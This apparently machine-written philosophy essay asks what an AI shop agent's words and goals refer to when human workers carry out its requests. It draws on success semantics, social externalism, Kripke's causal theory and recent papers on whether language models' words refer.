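# When an AI agent acts through people: what do its words and goals refer to?

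## Acting through people, and two accounts of what words and beliefs are about

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and sending messages. It can place an order or change a price without help, but it cannot carry a box. For much of what it sets out to do, it depends on human intermediaries, who read its messages and take the actions that lead to the outcome. The philosophical question is what makes the agent's words, beliefs and goals about that outcome when someone else brings it about. Philosophers use "reference" for the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about, and "content" for what a belief or sentence presents as true, or what a goal aims to make true.

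There are four possible answers. The first is that the agent's words already refer to particular things before anyone acts on them, because earlier speakers used those words for those things. The second is that reference depends on the person who carries out the request. The third is that a free human decision breaks the link between the agent and the outcome. The fourth is that people are part of the agent's means, as a van or a telephone line might be. Much of the argument between these views depends on two older theories, success semantics and social externalism, which philosophers developed for animals and people.

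### A kettle for 12 Mill Lane

Some businesses already run this way. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent, Luna, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, gave Luna a credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras, according to Blooloop. Luna then advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and chose whom to hire. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent hired a barista for the company's café in much the same way, since people still have to do the physical work.

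Here is a simpler, invented case. An agent that runs a shop has sold a kettle. It messages Dana, who works there, and asks Dana to take a kettle to the customer at 12 Mill Lane and, on the way, to have a post office clerk register the parcel. In this example, registering a parcel just means entering it in an official record, and the clerk then hands it back. Dana does both, the customer takes the parcel in, and Dana writes back that the job is done.

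People play four roles in this story. Dana is a courier, who moves things from one place to another. The kettle's arrival at Mill Lane is a physical fact that a delivery robot could also have brought about. The customer is a recipient, who decides whether to open the door, refuse the parcel or send it back next week. If the agent aims only to get the kettle to the doorstep, the customer decides after the goal has been achieved, but if it aims at a completed sale, the customer's decision is part of what the goal requires.

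The clerk turns an ordinary parcel into a registered one by making an entry in the record, which leaves the parcel physically unchanged. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle uses the term "status function" for a function that a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept it as having a certain status. His examples include a twenty-euro note and the president of the United States. If Dana had written the same words in the record, the parcel would not be registered, because Dana does not hold the clerk's office.

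Dana also acts as a reporter, telling the agent what happened. The report changes the agent's evidence without changing anything at Mill Lane, and it may be the only evidence available to an agent with no camera in the street.

In Searle's account, every utterance combines a content with a force, such as that of a statement, an order or a promise. A statement has to match the way things are, whereas a request is meant to get somebody to change things to match the words. The agent's request and Dana's report can therefore share a content, that the kettle is at 12 Mill Lane, even though the request is for Dana to fulfil and the report is true or false. The clerk's entry is what Searle calls a declaration, an utterance that makes something so by representing it as so, as when somebody adjourns a meeting by saying "the meeting is adjourned".

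### Words, beliefs and goals

What a word refers to, what a belief is about and what a goal aims at are different things. Suppose that the customer moved house last week and the agent has not heard. "Mill Lane" in the message still refers to the same street. The agent's belief that the customer lives at number 12 is still about that customer and that house, but it is false. The agent's goal is still for the customer to have the kettle, although a trip to number 12 will no longer achieve it. The agent may also have goals that are not in the message, such as getting a good review, which it doesn't mention in its note to Dana.

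Philosophers usually state the content of a belief or goal as a condition. A belief has a truth condition, which is what has to be the case for it to be true. A goal or desire has a fulfilment condition, which is what has to come about for the agent to get what it wanted. Words contribute to such conditions, but explaining how "kettle" came to apply to kettles does not yet explain how a state of a program came to be a belief or goal about a kettle.

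The word "kettle" applies to anything of a certain kind, whereas "the customer", "12 Mill Lane" and "this parcel" each pick out one thing. Suppose six identical kettles are on the shelf. The agent asked for a kettle, so any of the six would do. Dana wraps the third from the left, so there is now one particular parcel for the clerk to register. If the agent later writes "has this parcel arrived?", it is asking about the parcel with that kettle in it, although it had no part in choosing that kettle and may never have had an image of it.

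### Success semantics

Success semantics holds that a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on that belief fulfil the desires behind them. The theory goes back to a short passage by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in a symposium, Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). In Ramsey's example, a chicken avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it, and one might say the chicken believes such caterpillars are poisonous. The chicken has no word for poison, so something other than words has to connect its behaviour with poison. Ramsey suggested that the chicken's actions were "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". If the caterpillars are harmless, the chicken is missing a meal by avoiding them. In general, if a condition p is necessary and sufficient for a set of actions to be useful, those actions might count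 as a belief that p.

Ramsey offered this account only for simple beliefs. His essay treats beliefs that people express in words differently, beginning with names and the objects they mean. J. T. Whyte removed the restriction in 1990. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) sets out Whyte's principle that any belief combines with a desire to cause some action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that this action fulfils the desire, whichever desire it is. The principle doesn't require a belief to be a brain state, so a line in a shop agent's customer file is at least a candidate for a belief, provided that it affects what the agent does.

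The phrase "no matter which desire" is important here. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, define success as getting what one wants and warn against confusing a belief's truth condition with the results of an action. The results vary with the desire, while the truth condition is what stays constant in the world across all the actions the belief could prompt.

The agent's belief that the customer lives at 12 Mill Lane leads to different actions depending on what the agent wants. If it wants the customer to have the kettle, it sends Dana to that address. If it wants the customer to receive a bill, it has an invoice posted there. If it wants to spare existing customers its advertising, it takes 12 Mill Lane off the leaflet round. The results have little in common, but each action gets the agent what it wants only if the customer lives at 12 Mill Lane, so that is the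 content of the belief.

None of these actions rests on a single belief. The delivery, for example, also depends on a kettle being in stock and on Dana being at work. Nanay describes the standard way of handling this, which resembles solving simultaneous equations. If the belief about the address (B1) is true along with B2 and B3, one action is guaranteed to succeed. The same holds for a second action with B1, B4 and B5, and for a third with B1, B6 and B7. The content of B1 is then whatever condition secures the success of each action when the other beliefs are true. Philosophers dispute whether true beliefs ever guarantee success, and the question becomes pressing when people misread or refuse a message.

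An agent may also be only, say, 70 per cent sure of the address. According to Dokic and Engel, the principle applies directly only to full beliefs, which are simply true or false. A partial belief has the same content it would have if the agent held it as a full belief, so the 70 per cent measures the agent's confidence that the customer lives at 12 Mill Lane and is not part of the belief's content.

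Goals are treated in a similar way. In the basic version set out in *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad 2017), a state is a desire for some outcome if it tends to cause actions that would bring about the outcome if the agent's beliefs were true. This makes the content of desires depend on the content of beliefs, and vice versa, so Whyte gave a separate account of simple desires. On that account, a simple desire is for whatever outcome both makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to that outcome. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* gives the example of a glass of sour milk, which can end a desire for food. Nobody who drank it would be inclined to do the same when next hungry, so the desire was not for sour milk.

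The basic version gives the expected result in the shop example. The agent's goal is for the customer to have the kettle, because its message to Dana would bring this about if its beliefs were true, including its beliefs that Dana will read the message, understand it and go.

### Social externalism

Social externalism is the view that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on other people in the community. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for it in the 1970s. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and had exactly the same concept of each. Yet Putnam's word "elm" still applied to elms and "beech" to beeches, as they do when anyone else uses them. To show that no hidden mental difference was responsible, Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where people call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches", and where Putnam has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate. The duplicate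 is in the same psychological state as Putnam but means beech by "elm".

Putnam explains this by a division of linguistic labour, in which many speakers can use a word although only some can tell what it applies to. People wear gold rings, sell them and argue about the gold standard, relying on the few who can test whether a piece of metal really is gold. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, and complained that philosophers had thought of words too much as tools like a hammer, which one person can use alone. Some words do involve no division of labour. Putnam's example is "chair", and "kettle" is presumably another. "Registered" is closer to "gold", except that a post office clerk can register a parcel as well as check whether it is registered, while a metallurgist can only check whether a ring is gold.

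Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument from words to thoughts. A patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it in his wrists and fingers for years, but he also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. He gives up that belief when his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, sensations and words running through his head, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. The word does not mean arthritis in that community, and the man there has probably never had a thought about arthritis, although nothing inside him, described without mention of content, is different. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes Burge's step as adding linguistic and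 other social conventions to the things that determine content.

The patient's readiness to accept the doctor's correction is an example of deference, which means relying on other speakers to settle what one's own word or concept applies to. A shop agent could be in a similar position. Suppose it files every parcel with a tracking number as "registered". If the post office reserves the word for parcels in its official record, the agent's belief that an unrecorded parcel is registered would be false. If the post office uses the word for all tracked parcels, the same entry in the agent's files would be a different belief, and a true one. This assumes that a program's states can get their content from a community, as a patient's thoughts do.

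"Elm" and "arthritis" are words for kinds. The best-known account of names for individuals is Kripke's, in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, and the name spreads from one speaker to the next as if along a chain. A speaker at the far end who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist still refers to Feynman, even if the speaker could not tell him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann, or has forgotten where the name came up. Similarly, a speaker who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator refers to the orator, even if the speaker misremembers learning the name from Jones, who uses it for a German spy.

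Kripke offered this as a better picture of naming than its rivals, but declined to call it a full theory. In Sider's compact version, in *Kripke's Theory of Reference*, a use of a name refers to an object if it ends a chain of uses that began with an initial "baptism" of that object, and each user in the chain intended to refer to the same thing as the user before. The condition about intention rules out some chains. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The new use has a causal path back to the emperor but does not refer to him.

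"Mill Lane" has a history of this kind. A council once named the street, and residents and mapmakers passed the name on. The customer typed it into an order form, the agent copied it into a message, and Dana read it there. The central question about inherited reference is whether a language model can be a proper link in such a chain. "This parcel" has no comparable history, since earlier speakers have used the words for many other parcels. If the agent's use of them picks out the one on Dana's bicycle, it must be because of something about the present occasion, such as an order number or the fact that Dana wrapped that parcel.

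### Where the two accounts meet

Ramsey's chicken abstains without anyone's help and defers to nobody about the word "caterpillar". Burge's patient defers to a doctor, but the argument does not depend on what the doctor then does for him. Examples like these let a philosopher study success and deference separately. In the kettle example the two are connected, because the agent relies on the same few people to carry out its goals and defers to them about what its words mean.

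On success semantics, the agent's belief about the address gets its content from the conditions under which the agent's actions succeed. But the agent only sends a message. Dana wraps and carries the kettle, the clerk makes the entry, and the customer opens the door. If what they do counts towards the success of the agent's action, the content of the agent's belief depends partly on how other people behave. If it does not count, the action ends when the message reaches Dana's phone, and it is hard to see how that kind of success could connect the belief with a house on Mill Lane.

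According to social externalism, a community's usage determines what "Mill Lane" and "registered" refer to, whether or not anybody delivers anything. Dana and the clerk belong to that community. But Dana must also settle on one interpretation of the words before setting out, choosing one street and one of the six kettles, and the delivery succeeds or fails accordingly. Social externalism makes content depend on what other people mean, while the other theory makes it depend on what the agent's actions achieve, but in this case other people also produce those results.

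## Reference inherited from earlier speakers

Suppose the agent has sent its message but Dana has not yet read it. On the first of the four positions, "kettle" in that message already applies to kettles and "Mill Lane" already refers to a street, because the agent inherited both the words and their reference from earlier speakers. The words refer to the same things whether Dana delivers the kettle, takes it to the wrong house or deletes the message.

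Sceptics reply that the writer of a letter means something by it, whereas a language model may mean nothing by what it writes. Most of the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

### The natural history of a word

The usual case against reference in language models starts from how they learn. Developers train a model on text, so it receives strings of symbols. It has never tasted an apple and cannot sort apples from oranges. The arrangement of symbols does not settle what they stand for, so a system that has only the arrangement seems to have no way of connecting "apple" with apples. (A shop agent may also receive camera images, but the reply below is meant to work without them.)

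Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases adapted from Putnam. In the first, ants crossing the sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano and the marks in the sand do not, although they have the same shape.

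The difference lies in the history of Luke's word rather than in what he knows. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. He would have no experience of Peano and could not tell him from Gödel. His only substantial belief about Peano would be false of Peano and true of Gödel. He would still refer to Peano. The remaining explanation is a chain like the one in Kripke's account, running from Luke through the article back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen call this the word's natural history, which the ants' trail lacks.

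They use another of Putnam's examples to make the same point about words for kinds. On one version of Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. People there call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ, while ours refers to H2O. The words differ in reference because they have different liquids in their histories. Speakers' beliefs about composition cannot explain the difference, since it existed before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry.

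Suppose a language model trained on Luke's article produces Luke's sentence. The model has only symbols to go on, as the objection said, but those symbols came from people who were using "Peano" to refer to Peano. They are therefore, in Mandelkern and Linzen's phrase, "forms with particular histories of referential use". The model cannot inspect that history, but neither can Luke, who is partly wrong about it because he thinks the name traces back to the discoverer of incompleteness. If such ignorance does not prevent Luke from inheriting the reference, it does not prevent the model from inheriting it.

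The argument removes an obstacle but doesn't prove that models' words refer, because a model must also be connected to a word's history in the right way, as a member of the community that uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen think that models look more like Luke than like the ants, because models converse in apparently ordinary ways, but they present this only as initial evidence. Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to use it competently. Most people would accept that Izzy can write about Peano. This is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference, but weaker evidence about programs, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably means something by what he writes.

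### How training might preserve reference

Kripke holds that someone who picks up a name from earlier speakers must intend to use it with the same reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. The condition is an obstacle for a system that may have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the intention could be very slight and implicit, like a small child's, and they leave open whether a model could have one.

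In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states and therefore cannot intend anything. He argues that the names they produce still refer.

Koch first distinguishes picking up a name from using it later. People use familiar names more or less automatically. Once "Obama" is in someone's vocabulary, it keeps referring to Obama unless the speaker decides to use it for something else. A system that cannot form intentions cannot make that decision, so its lack of intentions doesn't stop a name it has already picked up from referring in later uses.

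Picking up the name is harder, because something has to tie the speaker's future use to other people's past use. In people, an intention does this. But Kripke included the intention in his account to rule out cases like the aardvark, and Koch argues that anything else that rules them out will serve. In a language model, training rules them out. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous quantity of human writing, so it comes to use words as the writers did. Koch grants that this depends on how developers happen to build models. They could train one to depart from human usage, and its names might then fail to refer as ours do.

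The argument extends beyond names to what philosophers call paradigm terms. People introduce such a term using samples, and it then applies to anything of the same kind. "Water", for instance, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. "Gold", "tiger" and "electron" are also paradigm terms, and Koch follows other philosophers in adding terms for social kinds, such as money and the point guard in a basketball team. Speakers pass these words on just as they pass on names, so a model can inherit them too. The agent could then inherit "kettle" and, very probably, "registered".

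Koch's conclusion concerns semantic reference (what a word refers to in the language), not speaker's reference (what somebody has in mind when using it). The two can differ, as when a person points out a wolfhound and calls it "that deerhound". Mandelkern and Linzen limit their claim in the same way. So "12 Mill Lane" in the agent's message could refer to a house even if the agent has no belief about the house and no goal of getting a kettle there. This leaves the agent's beliefs and goals unexplained, and Koch's version depends on assuming that the agent has none.

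Two critics doubt that training does what Koch needs. Green argues in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that models do not use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Someone who wrote "red" may have been looking at a beach ball, whereas a model works from the statistics of text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, a count that does not depend on what Kant meant by his sentences.

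The comparison is not quite fair to Koch, because counting the "and"s only produces a number, whereas a trained model writes "Peano" in roughly the places where people would, in sentences that people can check against the facts about Peano. Koch requires only that the name keep its reference, however much training differs from human learning. But this assumes that reliably matching past usage is enough for borrowing a word, which those who insist on intention deny.

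### Must a borrower mean to borrow?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the fullest case that meaning depends on intention. Its premises are that words have literal meanings on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models do not have intentions of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with an example of ambiguity. Sita says "a bat is stuck in the window". She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to mean that. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so her intention settled what her word meant even though her listeners had a better interpretation. They then argue more generally that any string of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages, and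 a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one of them.

They call the view they find in Mandelkern and Linzen "weak deference": a word keeps its usual meaning if its user acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it with that meaning. They object that this omits Kripke's requirement that the speaker intend to use the word with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone can acquire a word from other people without deferring to them, as the case of the aardvark's owner shows. A general intention to speak as others do would not be enough either, because it would not determine which of the two kinds of bat the speaker means.

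Suppose the agent tells Dana to leave the parcel "by the bank" if the customer is out, and Mill Lane has both a river and a branch of Barclays. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, there is no fact about which bank the message mentions. Dana will settle on one by treating the message as if a competent speaker had written it, but this gives the words only what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. They accept that this pretence is useful and that people can acquire knowledge through it.

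Their second premise requires only implicit attitudes, not conscious intentions. They define an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker goes on to say. They give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. The software that prepares text for a model splits it into frequently occurring chunks, which often don't match units of meaning. The chunk "bat" gets the same numerical code whether the text is about caves or cricket. And since training rewards the model for predicting text, any implicit intention it has would be to predict the next chunk.

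The point about "bat" holds only at the start of a model's processing, because the model then computes a new representation of each word based on the words around it. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, in which the representations of an ambiguous word clustered by sense. If internal states differ according to the sense of "bat" and also affect what the model writes next, they come fairly close to implicit intentions as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still answer that the clusters track how people use the word "bat", not the animals or the sports equipment. This objection is better than the one about codes, but it returns to the question of whether a connection to the world through other people's words is enough for reference.

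In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch argue against the first premise. They hold that externalism, the view that factors outside a speaker's head help to settle reference, never required speakers to defer to anyone. Their case is partly historical, since the word "deference" does not appear in the papers in which Putnam and Burge made their best-known arguments. They read Putnam's remarks about relying on others to recognise gold as concerning how to find out whether a ring is gold, not what gives "gold" its meaning. On their reading of Burge's argument, the second community simply has a different convention for "arthritis". The patient's willingness to be corrected by a doctor, which many readers take as central to the example, would then play no part in giving his word its reference. By the same reasoning, whether AI agents accept correction would not affect what their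 words refer to.

The absence of a word from a paper does not prove the absence of the idea, but Cappelen and Deutsch also offer counterexamples. People who wrongly defer to religious gurus, rather than doctors, as the experts on arthritis are still talking about arthritis when they use the word. Alfred, an anarchist who has read Kripke, has trained himself never to intend to use a name as others do. After his neighbour explains that the noise at night comes from a new baby, Alpha, Alfred complains that Alpha screams too much, and he is plainly talking about the baby.

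Cappelen and Deutsch add that the aardvark example never supported Kripke's requirement. It may show that an intention to rename something can break the link with earlier use, but it does not follow that preserving the link requires an intention to preserve it. Koch relies on the same asymmetry for a speaker's later uses of a name.

The Alfred example is a good argument against requiring a policy of deference. It is less useful for a system that has no intentions, because Alfred does want to complain about the child his neighbour mentioned. Green observes that if a speaker sincerely reported having no intention to refer to anyone by "Barack Obama", we would start to doubt that she was referring to Obama. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could likewise say that Alfred has an implicit intention, since his use of "Alpha" comes from a concept he formed while listening to his neighbour. The examples therefore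 support the claim that a speaker who refuses to defer can still refer, but extending that claim to a program that intends nothing depends on Koch's argument about training.

### Water and oxygen

Even if borrowers need no intentions, the history of a word may not be enough to settle what it refers to. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag makes this objection to Mandelkern and Linzen using a theory of explanation. On this theory, explaining why one thing happened and not another requires citing a difference between the two cases. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about a tenth of them. If John has paresis and José does not, a good explanation is that John had untreated syphilis and José did not, even though most people with untreated syphilis don't develop paresis.

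By this standard, a word's causal history explains well why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since speakers on Earth have been in contact with H2O and never with XYZ. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every water molecule contains oxygen, so earlier speakers who dealt with water were also dealing with oxygen, and the word's history includes both. "Kettle" raises the same problem, because nearly everything people have called a kettle had a handle, so the word's causal history leads back to handles as well as to kettles.

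Ostertag considers whether experts could supply the missing difference, since chemists speaking scientifically may use "water" only in the presence of pure H2O. But chemists' use of the word also varies. A chemist who asks for more warm water for a bath will accept ordinary water, while one studying isotopes may not. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right class of expert uses, and an account that mentions only causal history cannot explain how they do that.

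This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that history alone determines reference, but it also arises for people. When people say "water," they refer to water and not to oxygen, so something besides bare causal history must have settled the word's reference. If people settled it when they introduced the word and applied it to new samples, a later borrower does not have to settle it again, just as Luke did not have to decide whether "Peano" would refer to the whole man or to his beard. Koch's account distinguishes fixing a word's reference, which people do, from receiving it, which is all the model has to do.

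The remaining question is what a speaker must do to inherit a word's reference. Ostertag follows Kripke, who holds that reference passes from one speaker to the next through speakers' intentions. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if deference is inessential. He doubts that either condition holds, while Cappelen and Deutsch argue that deference is inessential.

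### Which words, and whether words refer at all

Dana's message contains more than names and words for kinds. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, complain that nearly all the examples in this debate are words like "Peano" and "water", which causal theories were designed for. "Democracy" and "love" have long histories of use, but it is hard to identify an object that they were first used to name. "Here", "now", "us" and "them" need a speaker with a place, a time and a group, and it is not obvious that a language model has a location. If the agent asks Dana to "bring the receipt back here tomorrow", "receipt" may inherit its reference from earlier speakers, but none of them fixed which place "here" would be or which day "tomorrow" would be.

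Baggio and Murphy go further and deny that words refer at all. People use words to refer, as the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1950. The word "lion" doesn't pick out anything by itself, but a person can use "that lion" to pick out an animal. On this view, Luke and the ants differ because Luke referred to Peano, not because of the marks they made. A reader who learned that a software bug had produced the message would have no reason to treat it differently from the trail in the sand.

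Baggio and Murphy recognise that this view has a drawback. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, and "Peano" in its output refers to nobody, the sentence is not false, and only readers' interpretations of it can be. The same would apply if a shop agent told a customer "your parcel was registered this morning" when it was not. The customer would want to say that the message was untrue, not that it invited an untrue reading. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the characters a model simulates, rather than the model itself, might be members of our linguistic community.

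Green offers a less drastic way to count the message as false. It uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a particular language, following its grammar. Suppose someone says "Mbwa anabweka", knowing no Swahili except which word is the noun and which is the verb. The speaker does not know that the sentence means that the dog barks, but has still uttered a sentence about a dog, and it may be true. Dust that settled into the same shape would not be a sentence, because grammar played no part in how it fell. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their ordinary meanings, whether or not they understand them. The argument covers "not", "every" and "if" as well as names, and it does not depend on any account of how each word originated.

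This is probably the most secure part of the first position for Dana's message, because it requires only the intentions of the community that gave the words their meanings. But a word's ordinary meaning doesn't always pick out one thing. Green accepts that when a model writes "Aristotle" and the context favours neither the philosopher nor the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, there may be no fact about which of them the name refers to.

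### Reference without a human-like mind

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what a theory of reference would look like if philosophers had not built it around human beings. Their example is SmartCredit, an invented neural network that gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550, which leads her bank to refuse her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Seeing every calculation would not tell her. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for the answer there to looking for a dollar bill's value in its molecules. The bill is valuable because of how people use it, and the score likewise gets its content from the system's history and its relations to people.

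Cappelen and Dever take an existing externalist theory, remove whatever is peculiar to humans and keep the general pattern. They do this with the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Their principle, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, is that a system can denote the object that is the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. In a person, the information associated with a name consists of beliefs. Koch suggests that in a language model it could consist of stored data about which words tend to occur near the name.

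Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a case about credit scores. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the most frequent source of that name in the training text is a famous boxer, the principle implies that when a model tells another Muhammad his credit score, its statement is about the boxer's score.

A different proposal also relies on intentions, but those of the people who built the system. A thermostat has no intentions, yet its display can state truly that the temperature is 70.3 degrees, because its makers designed it to state the temperature. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends this to language models. Their developers meant them to produce true and relevant sentences, and to the extent that they succeeded, the sentences have truth values and the names in them refer. The essay agrees with the sceptics that meaning has to come from somebody's purposes, and with Koch that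 the model's words refer. Dana still plays no part, since the purposes are the developers'.

### A parcel that no training text mentions

The discussion so far concerns words that earlier speakers had already used. The agent's model learned from text that people wrote before the customer placed this order, and none of it mentions this parcel or tomorrow's delivery. The problem of new particulars is how the agent's words could refer to individual things that no earlier speaker had talked about.

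Accounts on which a model passes on meaning as a photocopier does are especially open to objection. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defended a version in 2024. As Mandelkern and Linzen report, they argued that models are not members of our speech communities, but that their words refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model trained on a language with the same sentences as English but entirely different meanings would turn out exactly the same, so the model cannot be sensitive to intelligibility. This objection seems too strong, because a photocopier would also treat the two languages alike, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. The greater difficulty is "the novel reference problem", which Lederman and Mahowald mention in their title. When a model uses a new name for a new thing,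 there is no original whose reference the name could keep, as a copy's words can.

Training alone does not determine what even a simple name like "Mill Lane" refers to. Many towns have a Mill Lane, and the training text presumably mentions dozens of them. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models inherit reference from human language but points out that inheritance does not explain how a model selects among the things associated with an expression, such as Paris in France and Paris in Texas. In the kettle example, the chain that fixes the reference runs through the customer's order form, not through texts about other Mill Lanes.

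Koch allows for this kind of chain. If a user mentions a name in a chat and the model then uses it, the model could in principle inherit the reference from that user. Since developers usually don't train models on such messages, the inherited reference would be confined to that chat. An agent that stores the address in a customer file and reads it again next week avoids this limit, because the file carries the name from one session to the next.

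The same idea answers the objection about Muhammad, which works against a principle that considers only what a system received in training. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a case that suggests what to add to that principle. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends automated messages addressed to "Samuel". No employee has either man in mind, but each message is for one of them in particular, because it comes from the record that he created by filling in a form. If the credit-score system likewise looked up the name in a particular customer's record, the name would refer to that customer, however many articles about boxing the training text contained.

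An order number works much the same way. When the customer pays, the shop's software assigns the number 4417 to that sale alone. This is a baptism, though nobody needs to have witnessed it. The agent finds the number in the sales record and copies it into the message, so only two or three links connect the message to the sale. The chain depends partly on the record and partly on the agent's reliability in copying. A wrong digit would produce a message about another customer's order.

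But 4417 is the number of a sale, and no kettle or parcel has a number. When the agent wrote its message, six identical kettles were on the shelf and the parcel did not exist. The agent can still describe the parcel as "the parcel for order 4417". Its general words are inherited, the number has its own short chain, and together they apply to at most one thing, as long as Dana packs the order in a single box. "Tomorrow's delivery" works similarly once the date on the message fixes which day is meant. If Dana stays at home, there is no delivery for the phrase to describe, but the request still made sense.

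Words that pick something out on the spot, such as "this parcel", are harder to account for because they contain no description that only one parcel could satisfy. Green suggests that only agents with perception may be able to understand such phrases when they depend on seeing the object. If so, a shop agent with a camera might understand them, but one that works from text alone could not. When the phrase follows an order number in the same message, it can borrow its reference from the number. But if there are two parcels on the counter and the message says only "take this one first", the history of the words doesn't determine which parcel is meant. If the agent's intention doesn't either, the message fails to single out a parcel, and Dana will have to ask or guess.

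So inherited words can refer to new things when they are combined with records, numbers and dates from the present occasion. But what a description refers to can still depend on later events. The meaning of "the next mayor" is settled before an election, and the voters determine whom it applies to. Similarly, the agent's message sets the conditions for being the parcel for order 4417, and Dana makes one particular parcel meet them by picking up the third kettle from the left. A defender of inherited reference can say that Dana has changed what is in the shop, not what the message means. Yet the agent will go on to write about that parcel, and there was no such parcel for its words to refer to until Dana reached for the shelf.

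## Reference that depends on the person who carries out the request

Dana's part in producing the parcel suggests a second view, that the agent's words and beliefs get some of their reference from the person who carries out the request. The agent cannot see the shelf, but Dana can, and perhaps Dana's ability to pick out the right thing connects the agent's message to it.

Such a view has to explain how one mind's knowledge could give content to another's beliefs. O'Madagain's *Outsourcing Concepts* makes the fullest attempt, though it is about people rather than programs. A concept is outsourced when someone else's knowledge identifies its referent. The idea combines deference with success in action.

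### Deference and usefulness

Ned says that narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, is a disease of the nose. Like Burge's patient with arthritis, he has a false belief about a condition he could not identify himself. His doctor, or medical experts in general, fix what his concept refers to. O'Madagain states this as a principle called Deference, under which a belief is deferential if other people's minds fix the content of some of its terms.

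People also seem to learn things through concepts they have not mastered. If a reliable resident of Leipzig tells a visitor that the city's linden trees are lovely, the visitor can know this before arriving and still have to ask which trees are the lindens.

According to the other principle, Utility, a state is a belief if its owner can use it to turn desires into action. For example, someone who wants to be rid of arthritis and believes that artichokes cure it has a reason to get some artichokes. Utility is weaker than success semantics because it doesn't include the claim that the conditions for success determine what the belief is about.

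The two principles seem to conflict. If the person with arthritis does not know what artichokes are, believing that they are a cure looks useless. By Utility it would hardly count as a belief, whatever other people know about artichokes. It is also unclear why anyone would use limited memory to store a concept that works only with another person's help.

### The grocer and the Uzbek neighbour

In O'Madagain's main example, a neighbour tells someone with arthritis that artichokes will cure it. The listener knows only that artichokes are some kind of vegetable, but goes to the grocer and asks for them, and the grocer points them out. The belief has led to action even though the listener could not have identified an artichoke without help.

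The standard explanation is that the buyer really believes that whatever the neighbour means by "artichokes" cures arthritis. O'Madagain objects that this makes the belief partly about a word. Ned could reasonably deny that he was thinking about the word "narcolepsy", and a young child can believe that the stove runs on gas without having a concept of meaning. Ned and his doctor can also consider the same claim, which Ned accepts and the doctor rejects. If Ned's thought is about whatever the expert means by "narcolepsy", the doctor's must be too, which is absurd.

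A second neighbour, also reliable, says in Uzbek that artichokes cure arthritis. The listener knows no Uzbek but can still believe that whatever she said is true. If "whatever the speaker means" were enough to give a belief its content, the listener would now believe that artichokes cure arthritis. But believing that whatever she said is true does nothing to help the listener find a cure.

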